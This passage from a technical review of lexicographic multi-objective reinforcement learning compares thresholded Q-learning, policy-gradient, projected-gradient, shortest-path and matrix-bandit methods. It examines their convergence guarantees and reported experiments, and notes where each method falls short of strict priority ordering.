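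Tercan and Prabhu show that this method can fail in a small maze. The agent's first objective is to reach a goal, which gives the only reward for that objective, and its second is to avoid bad tiles. Suppose the threshold is 1 and γ is 0.9. The final step has a value of 1, the step before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. Every step except the last falls short of the threshold, so the agent takes the shortest path and ignores the bad tiles. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the algorithm passes the clipped value back to the previous step, where discounting pushes it below the threshold again.

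Without discounting, every action from which the agent can still reach the goal has a value of 1, including driving in circles. These actions all tie, so the agent may keep avoiding the bad tiles and never arrive. A strict order with no slack has the same problem if the first reward is the undiscounted chance of reaching a goal. The problem doesn't affect a robot whose first priority is to avoid injuries, because if a run already has the lowest attainable risk, delaying can't make it less safe.

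An earlier study had found that the algorithm also fails when the first objective gives rewards along the way, because it compares only future rewards with the threshold. For example, an agent with a 30-minute limit that has already used 20 minutes still acts as if it had 30.

### Learning from gradients

Policy-gradient methods describe the policy by a list of parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and do not choose between actions by comparing their values. For each reward, they estimate the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises the expected return fastest.

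Skalse and colleagues train such a policy on the first reward. They also train it on the second, at a slower rate, with a penalty whenever the first return drops below the level it has reached. The algorithm adjusts the size of the penalty as it learns. The slack allowed in the first return shrinks to zero, so the target is the strict order. How close the algorithm gets depends on the underlying learning method, which may only find a local optimum.

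Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three methods for constrained learning in three simulated environments, with ten runs each. In a grid with unsafe squares, their two policy-gradient versions collected the most reward and were about as safe as two of the constrained methods. Their value-based version was the safest but collected no reward. In a simulation of a busy road junction, the agents trained by every method learned to collect more reward but had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random. They call this failing gracefully. For designers who put safety first, this is worrying, because the agents pursued the lower priority without having made progress on the higher one.

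Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm improves the most important objective that has not reached its threshold. To protect the objectives above it, the algorithm adjusts the direction of each step to make an angle somewhat below 90° with each of their gradients. At exactly 90°, the return for a higher objective has a slope of zero, so if that return curves downwards, as it does near a peak, any step lowers it.

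They prove that this protects the higher objectives if all returns are concave and smooth and the steps are small, but the returns of neural-network policies are generally not concave. In a maze where avoiding bad tiles came first and speed second, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. In a maze of a kind where thresholded Q-learning fails, 4 of 10 runs did. The method attains the thresholded order rather than the strict one.

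### Projected gradients in LPPG-RL

*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes the thresholds. If g₁, …, g_M are the gradients of the returns in order of priority, the algorithm looks for the direction d closest to g_M that satisfies gᵢ · d ≥ 0 for every i. To first order, a step in this direction doesn't lower any return.

For example, let g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Following g₂ would lower the first return, since g₁ · g₂ = −1. Removing the conflicting part gives d = (0, 1), which raises the second return and leaves the first unchanged. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, nothing remains of g₂. With several gradients, the algorithm finds the closest permitted direction by removing the conflicts in turn and keeping track of what it removed.

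The agent could still get stuck, or spend its time near a low-priority goal and learn little about the higher priorities. The algorithm therefore picks a random number N at each update and uses only the N highest priorities. If no useful direction exists, it drops the lowest of these and searches again.

Qiu and colleagues prove convergence to a local or global lexicographic optimum, provided the step size is at most 2(gᵢ · d)/(Lᵢ‖d‖²) for every i, where Lᵢ bounds how quickly the gradient of the i-th return changes. In the example, g₁ · d = 0, so the largest permitted step size is zero. The same happens whenever a higher priority restricts the direction, so the guarantee doesn't cover the steps the method was designed to handle.

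Their main test uses a square map with an obstacle between the start and the goals. The agent should stay on the map, avoid the obstacle, reach one goal and then reach another, in that order of priority. The table shows the average returns over 10 training runs of a million steps each.

| Method | Stay on map | Avoid obstacle | Higher goal | Lower goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu | 98 | 0 | 631 | 246 |
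| Skalse and colleagues | 100 | −10 | 753 | 382 |
| LPPG-RL without random N | 98 | 0 | 199 | 604 |
| LPPG-RL | 96 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

Qiu and colleagues check whether each method completes each task, and LPPG-RL is the only one that completes all four. But it comes last if we compare the averages in strict order, because it has the lowest score for staying on the map. They attribute a similar shortfall in a one-goal version to exploration noise, which is plausible, since the differences are within the variation between runs. The experiment is good evidence that the method completes several ordered tasks, but we can judge it a success only if we tolerate some shortfall on the top priority.

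The same is true of their test with a simulated humanoid, which should stay upright, move forward and save energy, in that order. They compared LPPG-RL with PPO, a standard algorithm, trained on the usual weighted sum. LPPG-RL found a more useful balance than the default weights did. Over five runs, it scored 108 for moving forward, against 62 for PPO, and its energy penalty was 16 instead of 27. But it scored only 543 for staying upright, the first priority, against 571 for PPO.

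With one goal, the projection itself took 0.93 milliseconds per update, about a twentieth of the time taken by the fastest general-purpose solver tested, but with 100 goals it had no speed advantage.

### Shortest paths with a worst-step cost

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) covers planning with known probabilities, so there is no estimation noise. The first objective is to minimise the expected cost of the worst single step of a journey, and the second is to minimise the expected total cost.

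The ordinary Bellman update does not work when the goal is to minimize the expected cost of the worst step on a path, because the best choice can depend on the steps already taken. Suppose the worst step in one corridor costs 50 for certain, while the worst step in another costs 10 or 90 with equal probability. If the agent's worst step so far cost 10, both corridors lead to an expected maximum of 50. If it has already taken a step that cost 50, the first corridor leaves the maximum at 50, while the second raises its expected value to 70. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the highest cost so far to the state.

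This creates a new kind of loop. After one step that costs 20, further steps that cost 20 don't raise the maximum, so the agent can wander forever to avoid a gate that costs 30. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the journey to 200 steps and add a penalty of 1,000,000 for failing to arrive. They use the same kind of penalty for breaking mission rules, such as a requirement to visit certain cells in a given order.

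Zhang and colleagues test their algorithm on a grid, with an agent that sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. The agent must pass through one of two gates, which cost 30 and 90. Every other step costs 20. It took the gate that cost 30, both when only the worst-step cost counted and when the total cost and the mission rules were added. They show one trajectory for each case and do not test any other method, so the test only illustrates that the algorithm works on a small problem.

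With zero slack, the procedure keeps the two costs in strict order. But the mission rules, which should come before both costs, are enforced by a finite penalty. The costs of successful journeys differ by at most 70, so the agent could accept an increase of up to about 0.00007 in its chance of failure to reduce the cost of its worst step. The designers also can't require certain success, because an agent that can slip at every move always has a tiny chance of missing the deadline. If the slack is positive, the loss on the first objective can reach 200 times the slack, by the same argument as before.

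### Regret in lexicographic bandits

A bandit problem is a decision problem with a single state, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees a noisy reward. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025) studies lexicographic bandits, where rewards are ranked by priority and each has its own regret. It cites a known result for a single reward, that the number of trials needed to identify the best arm grows at least in proportion to 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap in average reward between the best arm and a competitor. Halving the gap therefore quadruples this minimum, and no number of trials can confirm that the gap is exactly zero.

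Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) handle ties in *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* by shrinking the slack as the learner becomes more certain. Each arm in their problem is a matrix, which could describe a combination such as a flight and a hotel. The expected reward depends on an unknown matrix whose rank r, a measure of its complexity, is low.

At each round, the learner tries the arm it is most uncertain about. Let c be the margin of error of its estimate for that arm. The learner then goes through the rewards in order and eliminates every arm whose estimate is too far behind the best remaining one. For the first reward, "too far" means more than 2c, because each of the two estimates can be off by up to c. A surviving arm can therefore be up to 4c worse than the true best arm on that reward.

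The learner also needs a bound on how much such an arm could gain on the second reward by being worse on the first. Xue and colleagues assume that no arm's gain on a lower reward exceeds w times its largest loss on a higher one. A surviving arm can then be up to 4wc better than the best arm on the second reward, so the slack has to be (2 + 4w)c to avoid eliminating the best arm. For the third reward, the slack is (2 + 4w + 4w²)c.

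As c shrinks, so does all the slack, and the choices approach the strict order. After T rounds, the regret on the i-th of m rewards is at most of order

(1 + w + … + wⁱ⁻¹) · √m · (d₁ + d₂) · r · √T,

apart from logarithmic factors, where d₁ and d₂ are the dimensions of the matrices. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round approaches zero.

The assumption about w is strong, because it implies that a finite penalty would also identify the best arm and it excludes cases like the robot whose risk is the square of its speed. Even when the assumption holds, w can be very large. In the example of the short and long routes, where the injury penalty had to be above 6,000, w must also be at least 6,000. This makes the slack on the second reward about 12,000 times as wide as on the first.

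Xue and colleagues also analyse a learner that adds up the rewards with weights based on w. Its bound has the factor 1 + (1 + w) + … + (1 + w)ᵐ⁻¹ for every reward, in place of the first two factors above. With two rewards and w = 6,000, this factor is 6,002. Keeping the rewards separate lowers it to about 1.4 for the first reward but raises it to about 8,500 for the second. The guarantee is much better for the first reward and slightly worse for the second, though bounds of this kind leave out constants.

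In experiments with three rewards, 10,000 rounds and 10 trials, however, the weighted-sum learner had the lowest regret on the second and third rewards. The lexicographic learner had relatively large regret on the first reward, partly because it spent 3,000 rounds exploring, as did the weighted-sum learner. Both did much better on the two lower-priority rewards than either a method that learns only the first reward or a lexicographic method that ignores the matrix structure.

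The lexicographic learner took about 4 seconds per trial and the weighted one about 228. The difference comes from how they update their estimates, not how they compare rewards. The lexicographic learner uses only the latest observation, while the weighted one reprocesses its whole history every round.
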